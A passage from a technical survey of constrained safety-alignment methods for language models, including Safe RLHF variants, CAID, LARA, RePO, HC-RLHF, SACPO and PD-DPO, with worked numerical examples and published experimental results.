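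For example, suppose a network can shift probability between A and B but can't change C's probability of 0.20. At λ = 0.377, the best model it can represent gives A 45% of the time and B 35%, with an average cost of about 0.10, which exceeds the limit. Meeting the limit requires λ = 0.391. A developer can't determine this from the reference model's answers, and has to train the network and measure the result.

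*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* defines a second dual function that takes the maximum only over models the network can represent. It is still convex in λ because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, but it may have corners, and evaluating it requires training a network.

### CAID: correcting the multiplier after training

The same paper introduces CAID (constrained alignment via iterative dualization), which starts from the one-shot λ and corrects it.

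1. Train the language model with DPO for the current λ.
2. Sample new answers from the trained model and measure its average safety improvement g over the reference model.
3. Update the multiplier to max(0, λ − η(g − b)), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat with the new λ.

If the model falls short of the required improvement b, λ rises. In theory, each round trains the model to its optimum, but in the experiments each round was one pass through the data. Four rounds gave the language model as much training as the one-shot method's four passes.

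The paper's theorems express the remaining error through the parametrisation gap ν. A gap of ν means that for every possible set of answer probabilities, the network can represent one that differs from it by at most ν, both in total absolute difference and in KL divergence from the reference model. For the one-shot λ, the average cost of the best model the network can represent then differs from that of the true optimum by at most

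√(2L · (M + β + Mλ) · ν),

where L is an upper limit on the curvature of D, and M is the largest absolute value of the reward or of the amount by which an answer misses or beats the constraint. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires a gap four times smaller. In the three-answer example, M is 3 and L can be set to 9, so even a gap of 0.01 allows an error of almost one point.

The corresponding bound for CAID is

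2√((L + L²/μ) · (M + β + Mλ) · ν),

where μ is the curvature of D at its minimum and λ is now the multiplier that minimises the network's own dual function. Since μ can't exceed L, this is at least twice the one-shot bound when the two multipliers are similar. The theorems show that both methods approach the optimum as ν shrinks, but they don't explain why CAID should do better. A further theorem allows for sampling noise and incomplete training, but it covers only the best multiplier reached during the run, which may not be the last.

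The evidence for CAID is therefore experimental. The first experiments used Alpaca-7B, the Peking University data and the Beaver scoring models, with required safety gains from 3 to 9.

| Required safety gain | One-shot: safety gain | CAID: safety gain | One-shot: helpfulness gain | CAID: helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
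| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

CAID reached the required gain in six of the seven cases, and its model was more helpful than the one-shot method's in all seven. The one-shot method fell well short of the smaller targets but came closer than CAID to the target of 9, which CAID overshot by 2.4 points. CAID's results for required gains of 3 and 4 are identical in every published digit, so they probably come from a single model, which would leave only six independent comparisons.

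The one-shot results are also much worse than those of Huang and colleagues, who used the same starting model, data and scoring models. Huang and colleagues predicted a gain of 4.24 and measured gains between 3.89 and 4.38, while the later experiments targeted a gain of 4 and measured 1.88. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The later experiments used more passes through the data and batches twice as large, with the same learning rate. Details like these may matter as much as the multiplier, and a correction based on the trained model can compensate for them even if nobody identifies the cause.

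The correction adds a moderate amount of computation. CAID took about six hours per model, two and a half hours more than the one-shot method. The extra time went on generating and scoring 64 answers to each of 600 prompts in three further rounds.

### Two constraints at once

The dual function can handle several constraints, each with its own multiplier. It remains convex, and the best multipliers are unique unless the constraints overlap completely. For instance, if two cost models always gave the same scores, only the sum of their multipliers would matter.

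*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* reports a test of CAID with separate requirements for harmlessness and humour. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Small existing models scored helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on 2,000 test prompts.

Models trained with CAID met both requirements in seven of 14 combinations of targets and missed one requirement by less than 0.04 points in another four. The misses were larger in the other three. With targets of 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour, the gains were 0.18 and 0.94. With modest targets of 0.2 for both, humour improved by only 0.04. A developer would therefore still have to check whether a model met each target.

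Stricter requirements left less room for helpfulness. Its gain fell from 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2 to −0.02 when both were 1.

### LARA: applying the multiplier during generation

A developer can also use the computed λ without training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, which computes λ from a small set of prompts and then steers a frozen model with the combined score r − λc.

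LARA uses an absolute limit on average cost and finds λ by binary search, which works because the average cost never rises as λ grows. In the three-answer example, a search between 0 and 1 would first try 0.5, where the average cost is −0.80, so λ is too high. It would then try 0.25, where the average cost is 0.86, so λ is too low. Each further step halves the remaining range.

The simplest way to apply λ is best-of-n sampling with the combined score. The paper treats λ as exact for this method, but λ is calculated for the tilted model, which best-of-n only approximates. The number of answers n replaces β in setting how strongly the system selects, so λ has no effect when n = 1. In the three-answer example with λ = 0.377, best-of-2 has an average cost of −0.78 instead of 0 and an average reward of 0.86 instead of 1.09. Averaging over many varied prompts should reduce such errors, but a developer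 still has to check the average cost for the chosen n.

Other versions apply the score to each token as the model writes. To follow the tilted model exactly, the probability of token yₜ after the tokens y_{<t} would have to be proportional to

π₀(yₜ | x, y_{<t}) · E[exp((r − λc)/β) | x, y_{<t}, yₜ],

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so token-level methods replace it with an estimate, and LARA's λ comes with no guarantee for them.

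The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which are newer than Alpaca-7B's base model but were tuned on the same Alpaca data. With best-of-n, multipliers below the computed value exceeded the cost limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The computed value also met the limit in a test with Llama-3.1-8B. The approximation therefore seems to work reasonably well in practice.

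When the later "unified" Beaver models scored responses to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, best-of-n with the computed λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the weights unchanged. For Llama, best-of-n was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains on preference data, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF did best overall. GPT-4o mini's ratings of best-of-n barely changed with λ, even when λ was zero, so the evidence that choosing the right multiplier helps comes mostly from the Beaver models' scores.

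All three token-level methods were less helpful than the starting model, according to the Beaver scores. The strongest, CD-Q, trains a separate model to predict the expected score of the finished answer, which is close to what the exact formula requires. ARGS, one of the two weaker methods, scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones.

λ needs to be computed only once, but using it during generation adds computation to every request. With best-of-16, for example, the language model writes 16 complete answers, and the reward and cost models score each one. Generating the answers in parallel limits the delay but not the total computation. Token-level methods avoid writing many complete answers, but they must score candidate tokens at every step. MoCAN and CAID do their extra computation during training, so the trained model answers at its normal speed. LARA therefore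 suits a developer who has few requests, changes the harm limit often or can't alter the model's weights.

### Steering with a safer model instead of a cost limit

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced AlignBeam, which steers a frozen model without a reward or cost model. It is meant for models that lost some of their safety training when developers specialised them in fields such as medicine or finance. For the first few tokens, AlignBeam mixes the specialised model's probabilities with those of a small, safer model:

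α · p_safe + (1 − α) · p_specialised,

where α is the mixing weight. The system then renormalises the result. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so AlignBeam converts the safer model's likely tokens to text and back into the specialised model's vocabulary. After the opening, the specialised model continues alone. In the default setting, the system produces three answers and a small language model picks the safest.

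The average refusal rate of five models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate jailbreaks, it rose by only 1.5 percentage points, and the finance model refused less often than before. With Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on a set of harmless but difficult requests rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. Accuracy in mathematics and medicine fell by 0.4 percentage points on the two tests that Chawla and colleagues ran. Generation took about twice as much computation as usual with one answer and five times as much with three.

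LARA turns a chosen cost limit into a setting, but AlignBeam has no harm constraint of this kind. Its developers set α by hand, and no value of α corresponds to a particular level of harm, so a developer has to test a setting to find out how safe it is. Raising α above 0.5 made little difference to refusals. AlignBeam's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a cost model's scores, which may be wrong for specialised medical or financial answers.

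AlignBeam relies heavily on the opening of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, mixing just three tokens raised AdvBench refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%. When the mixing covered six tokens, a specialised mathematics model sometimes refused and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for that model.

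## On average, for every response, or with high confidence: what meeting the constraint means

Safe RLHF, one-shot alignment, CAID and LARA all constrain average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

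Compensation can also occur within a single prompt. In the three-answer example, the best model with an average cost of zero still gives full harmful help (answer A) 41% of the time. A separate average limit for each prompt would rule out the case of −10 and +5, but not the three-answer case.

Lowering the limit on average cost below zero can still leave most answers with costs above zero. For example, if costs can fall as low as −20 and the limit is −3, almost 85% of a model's answers could have costs just above zero, as long as the rest have costs of −20.

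### Ruling out every unsafe answer

A per-response constraint is the strict version from which Dai and colleagues started, with a cost of at most zero for every answer. The best model under it drops the unsafe answers and tilts the safe ones by reward as usual:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) if c(x, y) ≤ 0, and π(y | x) = 0 otherwise.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, refusal (B) has a weight of 0.3 and safe partial help (C) a weight of 0.2 · e = 0.54. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The average reward is 0.64 instead of 1.09, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.81 nats instead of 0.02.

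Refusals rise only slightly, from 32% to 36%, while safe partial help more than doubles from 27%. Under the average constraint, a refusal's cost of −3 offsets the cost of harmful answers and so allows more of them, which is why the best model favours refusals over partial help. Under the per-response constraint, being safer than necessary has no value, so the best model favours partial help (C) for its higher reward.

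The large divergence is unavoidable. Let S be the probability that the reference model gives a safe answer to a prompt. For any model that gives only safe answers,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π₀ restricted to safe answers) − ln S.

The first term is never negative, so the divergence is at least −ln S. With S = 0.5, as in the example, this minimum is 0.69 nats. A model that dropped A and kept the other two in the same proportion would have exactly this divergence. The remaining 0.12 nats come from shifting probability from refusal to partial help.

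A per-response constraint therefore requires little change to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. At S = 0.99, the minimum change is 0.01 nats. For Alpaca-7B, whose answers to Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts were harmful 53% of the time, the minimum averages at least 0.76 nats. It would be higher if the harmful answers were concentrated on certain prompts.

Training can only approach the exact solution, either through reinforcement learning or, as in SafeDPO, through changes to the preference data.

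### RePO: penalising only the unsafe answers

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost c with the rectified cost max(c, 0). Safe answers then count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. For the costs of −10 and +5, the rectified costs are 0 and 5, which average 2.5. The average rectified cost is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe answer, so requiring it to be zero is equivalent to the per-response constraint. Reinforcement learning can estimate the rectified cost from samples because it is still an average.

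RePO's objective is

E[r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

No model can have an average rectified cost below zero, so none can meet the limit with room to spare. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, a finite λ may therefore not be enough to enforce the limit. In the three-answer example with β = 1, A's probability is 18% at λ = 1, 1.1% at λ = 2 and 0.05% at λ = 3, but no finite λ brings it to zero.

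Peng and colleagues therefore let λ rise but never fall. After each batch, the update is

λ ← min(λ + α · (average rectified cost in the batch), λ_max),

where α is a step size. The upper limit λ_max stops the penalty from growing out of control. It also means that a small share of unsafe answers can remain.

Rectification needs some care because PPO compares an answer's cost with the expected cost instead of using the raw cost directly. If the expected cost is +5, an answer with a cost of +2 is better than expected, and rectifying this difference would remove the penalty even though the answer is unsafe. RePO avoids this by splitting each batch according to raw cost. It optimizes only the reward for safe answers and uses Safe RLHF's combined score of reward and cost for unsafe ones.

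To test for safety compensation, Peng and colleagues started training from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, as theory predicts when the limit is already met. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

RePO also gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF when both started from Alpaca-7B or Llama-3.2-3B. Peng and colleagues attribute this to rectification, but it may also be because RePO's penalty never falls, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier can. Comparing RePO with Safe RLHF run at several stricter limits would show more clearly how much rectification contributes.

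### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty on the average

CS-RLHF, the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also uses rectification, but it takes the average first. Its objective subtracts

λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − t, 0),

with a fixed λ. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero, whereas RePO would penalise the second answer. The paper acknowledges that its objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argues that a constraint on every answer would make training brittle. However, it also criticises Lagrangian methods for guaranteeing safety only on average and calls per-instance guarantees essential against jailbreaks, which its own training objective does not provide.

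Setting λ to at least R/ε guarantees that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε, where R is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. A larger violation would incur a penalty greater than R, which no reward could offset. The published proof assumes that the best allowed model has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be negative, the gain from breaking the limit can be as large as 2R, so λ must be twice as high.

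A much smaller λ is enough in the three-answer example. With β = 1, any fixed λ above 0.377 gives exactly the same optimum as the multiplier computed from the dual function. A has a probability of 0.41 at this optimum, and the penalty is already zero there, so increasing λ further changes nothing.

In real training, however, all the answers scored as safe at λ = 30, but many became much less helpful. One possible reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches. A batch can exceed the limit by chance, and a large λ then pushes the model strongly toward caution.

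CS-RLHF's cost model was trained on absolute labels for 2,500 prompt-answer pairs, including harmless answers that contain words such as "hacking". Annotators marked an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's apparent intention. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, so a developer must choose a threshold, such as 0.5, to separate safe from unsafe answers.

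People checked this cost model and the one from Safe RLHF on 1,000 answers written by a Safe RLHF model. The new cost model rated 786 answers safe, and people agreed on 714. The older one rated only 94 safe, and people agreed on 86. People therefore agreed with about 91% of each model's safe ratings, but the older model rejected at least 628 answers that people considered safe. This gap may reflect the prompts, many of which combined alarming words with harmless intentions, more than ordinary use. Peng and colleagues found that a Beaver cost model rated about 91% of Safe RLHF's answers to the Peking University test prompts safe.

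CS-RLHF's language model also resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks much better than Safe RLHF's did. However, CS-RLHF's own cost model both guided its training and scored this test, which favours CS-RLHF.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some methods allow a few violations but limit their number or severity. One way is to relax the constraint only where it is hardest to meet. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier. An example that keeps violating its constraint gains weight, and safe examples can't compensate for it. In the paper's safety task, the model must refuse each harmful prompt with at least one chosen probability and each harmless prompt with at most another. Training can loosen the limit for individual examples, but the penalty grows with the square of the change, so loosening one limit by 2 adds the same penalty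 as loosening four by 1. In tests on small models, this reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance. The multipliers apply only to training examples, so they don't guarantee that the model will meet the constraints on new prompts.

A chance constraint instead limits the share of violations. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply one to fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task. At most 5% of a set of safe answers may drop in log probability by more than 0.1 nats after fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that limiting the average drop also limits how often violations occur, but violations can still be frequent. If no drop is negative and the average is 0.05 nats, up to half of the answers can drop by 0.1 nats.

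Training can't use a count of violations directly, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother upper bound. With their settings, this bound is ten times the average of max(loss, 0), so the method limits an average of rectified values, much as RePO does. At each step, the method changes the fine-tuning gradient only as much as needed to keep this average within the limit.

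They tested the method by fine-tuning models on data in which half of the examples were harmful. When Qwen-3.5-4B learned to classify film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers from 35.0% to 54.6%, while the constrained version ended at 34.0%. On grade-school mathematics, the constrained version gave harmful answers 36.0% of the time, compared with 63.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy was only 26.7%, compared with 63.3%. The constraint also preserves existing harm. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 78.6% of the time before this fine-tuning and 77.6% afterwards.

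Hounie and colleagues object that a chance constraint treats all violations alike, so the permitted 5% could be extremely harmful. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total. In the three-answer example, keeping the average cost of the worst 10% of answers at or below zero would limit A's probability to 2.5%. The table compares this constraint with the others, all with β = 1.

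| | A, full harmful help | B, refusal | C, safe partial help | Average reward | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 0.02 |
| At most 5% unsafe | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Worst 10% at most 0 on average | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No unsafe answers | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Reducing A to 5% causes most of the loss in reward. Removing the last 5% lowers the reward only slightly more but adds 0.20 nats of divergence.

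### RAD: constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the full distribution of the trained model's costs with that of the reference model. Suppose we sort each model's answers from lowest cost to highest. If the trained model's cost is never higher than the reference model's at the same position, its costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Its safest, typical and worst answers are then all at least as safe as the reference model's.

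RAD's actual constraint is weaker. Writing Q(q) for the cost at position q in the order, from 0 to 1, it requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q₀ belongs to the reference model, w sets how much each position counts and κ is the required improvement. The formula counts improvements but ignores positions where the trained model is worse.

In the three-answer example, suppose training changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The additional refusals lower the cost by 2 points over 15% of the order, so with equal weights the improvement is 0.30. The new model would satisfy the constraint for κ = 0.30 even though it gives harmful help more often. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee holds in full only if no position gets worse, and they expect training to come close to this in practice.

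Putting more weight on the highest costs makes this loophole smaller. If all the weight were on the worst 10%, the extra refusals in the example would have no effect. Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD with seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, after tuning the model on the Alpaca data. Their cost model rated 55% of the starting model's answers safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. Weighting only the worst costs raised RAD's share to 97%, and four weightings that gradually increased with cost gave 94% to 96%. Equal weights gave 92%, and weighting only a narrow band of the ranked costs gave 88%, so the benefit seems to come from emphasizing the worst answers.

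The reward model scored the version with 97% safe answers as less helpful than Safe RLHF, and three of the four gradual versions as about as helpful. GPT-4o mini rated most of the tail-weighted versions modestly better than Safe RLHF on unfamiliar adversarial prompts, but not the version with equal weights.

The percentages need some caution because the cost model learned from rankings alone, so its zero is somewhat arbitrary.

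### HC-RLHF: testing a model before accepting it

A measured average can fall below the limit by luck, even when the true average is above it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which adds a statistical test to guard against this.

1. Set aside some prompts that training will not use.
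2. Train the model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
3. Let the trained model answer the reserved prompts, and score the answers with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true average cost. Accept the model if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For m answers with average cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound is c̄ + q · s/√m, where q comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the permitted error rate δ. Suppose δ is 10%, the limit is 0, the measured average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 8. With 100 answers, the upper bound is about +0.7, so the method rejects the model. With 4,000 answers, it is about −0.14, and the method accepts it.

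The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ. This assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption but requires costs within a known range. The guarantee applies only to a single test. A developer who keeps retraining and testing until a model passes could have a much higher chance of accepting an unsafe one. With ten independent attempts and a 10% risk each time, that chance could reach 65%.

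In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but every trained model passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches models that exceed the limit.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B once for each of five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's pessimistic training probably explains the difference, since it works like a stricter limit. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's answers on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

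Even with high confidence in the average, low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones. A model that gives harmful help 41% of the time can pass, however many prompts are tested, if its average cost is slightly below the limit. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary because the cost model, like RAD's, was trained without safety labels.

Testing the share of unsafe answers would be more informative. If people judged 3,000 independent answers and found none unsafe, the true share would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

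### Keeping every model safe during training

Most of these methods check the constraint only for the final model, but violations during training also matter if people read the answers to give feedback or if a developer deploys an intermediate version.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every model that training runs to meet the harm constraint. This includes the slightly altered copies that their method uses to find out which changes people prefer. The objective adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward:

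E[r(x, y)] + η · ln(margin),

where the margin is the distance between average harm and the limit, and η sets the strength of the barrier. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, which pushes the model away from the limit. The method estimates the margin cautiously, so a measured margin of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts as 0.15. It also keeps each update small enough to use up no more than half of the margin.

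Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, all the models stay within the limit and the last one comes close to the best allowed reward. But the starting model must already be safe. In the three-answer example, the reference model's average cost is 0.40, so the method could not start if the limit were zero.

They tested the new method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct against the multiplier method of Liu, Kline and Wei. The new method never broke the limit, while the older one broke it at 43.5% of its steps. The new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the older one reached 2.94. The experiment changed only eight numbers in the model, and the Beaver models simulated the human judgments. With these settings, a run of 300 steps needs more than 150 million judgments, so the method is far from practical with real people. The method constrains average harm, so a model that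 stays within the limit at every step can still give harmful answers.

### What every guarantee assumes

All these guarantees concern the cost model's scores, not actual harm. If the cost model in the three-answer example wrongly gave A a cost of −0.5, every answer would count as safe. The average and per-response constraints would then both allow the model to help fully with the harmful request 81% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model.

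A false alarm affects the per-response constraint much more than the average constraint. If the cost model gives safe partial help a cost of +0.5 instead of −1, refusal is the only permitted answer, so the model always refuses. Under the average constraint, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.40, 0.43 and 0.17, so the model would still give some useful help. A stricter constraint therefore depends more on separating safe from unsafe answers accurately.

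The guarantees also assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training or testing. HC-RLHF's guarantee explicitly requires this, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a similar warning about the prompts used to calculate λ. An average constraint can fail merely because the mix of prompts changes. For example, if a model's average cost is −6 on ordinary prompts and +4 on adversarial ones, it meets a limit of −3 only if adversarial prompts make up at most 30% of the total.

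A per-response constraint doesn't depend on the mix of prompts, as long as it holds for every prompt. But training can enforce it only on the prompts and answers it samples, and attackers look for ones it didn't sample.

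## Building the constraint into preference data

Several methods need less compute than Safe RLHF because they don't use reinforcement learning. They build the harm constraint into the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or into the order in which the model learns from them, and then train with DPO or a closely related method. They differ mainly in how they treat a pair whose more helpful answer is also the more harmful one.

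### Relabelling pairs by reward and cost

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which keeps the multiplier λ but replaces PPO with repeated DPO runs.

1. Score both answers in every stored pair for reward and cost. This happens only once.
2. In each pair, mark the answer with the higher combined score r − λc as preferred.
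3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.
4. Let the trained model answer 1,000 prompts four times each, and average the costs.
5. Raise λ if the average exceeds the limit, lower it otherwise, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds, the developer keeps the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. CAID later used much the same loop but started from a computed λ.

The proof behind C-DPO requires random labels, like those of MoCAN. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always prefer the higher-scoring answer, which discards the size of the difference. In the three-answer example, the combined scores rank C (safe partial help) above B (refusal) and B above A (full harmful help) for every λ between 1/3 and 1/2, so all these values produce the same labels and the same training. With thousands of prompts, the labels switch at different values of λ, so the average cost still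 changes with λ, but λ no longer has the exact meaning it has in the dual function.

Liu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B tuned on BeaverTails and set the limit at zero. The multiplier settled near 0.4.

| | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

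The model with λ = 0.4 met the limit, but its costs had a standard deviation of 16.7, so a large share of its answers probably had costs above zero. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it explained how to scout a route and hide the goods from customs, while the model with λ = 1 described import licences.

Beaver-v1 is far below the limit, so its low reward doesn't show how well Safe RLHF would do at the limit. The model with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison, with 2.5 points more reward and 2.2 points more cost. Even so, the two methods started from different models.

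### Training for one goal, then the other

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, by Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), introduced SACPO, a method that needs no reward or cost model. It first trains the reference model for helpfulness, then uses the resulting model as the reference for safety training.

Two steps can reach the same optimum as one because an exponential of a sum is a product. For a given λ, the best model is

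π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−λ · c(x, y)/β).

The first two factors are, up to a constant for each prompt, the best model for reward alone, π_r. The formula therefore becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_r(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/(β/λ)).

This is again an exponentially tilted model, but with π_r as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ as the KL penalty. DPO can find it from safety comparisons with the loss

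L(π) = −E[ln σ((β/λ) · (ln(π(yₗ | x)/π_r(yₗ | x)) − ln(π(yₕ | x)/π_r(yₕ | x))))],

where yₗ is the less harmful answer and yₕ the more harmful one.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, helpfulness training gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12. Safety training with a penalty of 1/0.377 = 2.65 then multiplies these by 0.32, 3.10 and 1.46. Renormalising gives 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, the same solution as before. PECAN uses the same components but trains three models instead of two.

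The order of the steps makes no difference in theory, and the two datasets need not share prompts or a format. A developer can also start from an existing helpful model and add only the safety step. But the argument holds only for this form of the KL divergence and only if both steps reach their exact optima.

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones, and preferred SACPO's models to Safe RLHF's on both. Reversing the order of the helpfulness and safety steps usually gave similar results, but not at every setting. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. It worked well for the helpfulness step but badly for the safety step, and they could not identify why.

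SACPO has no procedure for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ and measured the resulting models, so training does not use the harm limit. Their bounds on lost reward and excess harm contain the exponential of 2/β times an error term, which includes the distance between the chosen λ and the right one. The bounds therefore become very loose when β is small.

### Averaging the weights

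P-SACPO, a variant, looks for the right λ without further training. It averages the weights of the model trained only for helpfulness, for which λ is 0, and a model whose safety step used a deliberately large multiplier, λ̄. The safer model's share of the average is q.

This might work because averaging the two models' log probabilities in these proportions, then renormalising, gives exactly the optimum for a multiplier of qλ̄. With λ̄ = 1 in the three-answer example, q = 0.377 would give the right solution. Averaging the weights does the same only if log probabilities change roughly in proportion to the weights, which is plausible for small changes but unproven here.

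With q at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, P-SACPO balanced helpfulness and safety better than averaging a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety. One likely explanation is that both of the models P-SACPO averages have had the full helpfulness training, so averaging dilutes only the safety training. The developer still has to measure each mixture to find one that meets the limit.

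### Primal-dual DPO

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adds a rule for updating λ. Its method, PD-DPO, first trains π_r with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains a second model on harm comparisons using the current λ, measures that model's average cost, and uses the result to set the next λ.

Du and colleagues derive the loss for the second model by solving the combined optimum for the cost and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. They compute the difference in reward between two answers from π_r and π₀, so no reward model is needed. The π₀ terms cancel in what they call a rearranged objective, leaving exactly the loss of SACPO's safety step. For a fixed λ, the two methods therefore have the same optimum. The released SACPO model uses β/λ = 0.025, the same ratio as PD-DPO with β = 0.1 and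 λ = 4, so any difference between those two models comes from details such as the learning rate and batch size.

PD-DPO trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three. Du and colleagues ran it with a fixed λ on one processor with 96 GB of memory, which they say is too little for Safe RLHF. PD-DPO's memory advantage over C-DPO is less clear, because C-DPO scores the stored answers in advance and doesn't need the reward and cost models in memory during DPO. C-DPO ran on one 40 GB processor by training only low-rank additions to the weights.

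What PD-DPO adds in theory is an upper bound on both lost reward and excess cost. The bound has three parts:

- an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of updates to λ;
- an error from estimating average cost, which shrinks as people judge more of the model's answers;
- an error from learning reward and cost from a fixed dataset, which is large if the data rarely include the answers that the best model or the trained models would give.

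The last part also grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers, which makes the bound too large to be useful for a real language model. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds, not to the one from the last round. Another version collects new comparisons and favours unfamiliar answers. This removes the dependence on the original dataset, but the bound still depends on the number of possible prompts and answers.

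The main experiments on Alpaca-7B keep λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. On the Peking University test prompts, the models with λ from 2 to 4 scored about as well as P-SACPO but worse than Beaver-v3. An adaptive version starts from the λ = 2 model and uses a Beaver cost model. After 20 training steps, it reportedly did better than P-SACPO but still worse than Beaver-v3.

Du and colleagues' own results cast some doubt on the claim that adapting λ helps. Raising the cost limit from 1.4 to 1.6 increased average cost by 8.1 points and reward by 14.0. At the chosen limit of 1.495, the model had an average cost of 3.0 and a reward of −10.0. With λ fixed at 3, both were better, with an average cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.1.

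### SafeDPO: keep, swap or drop

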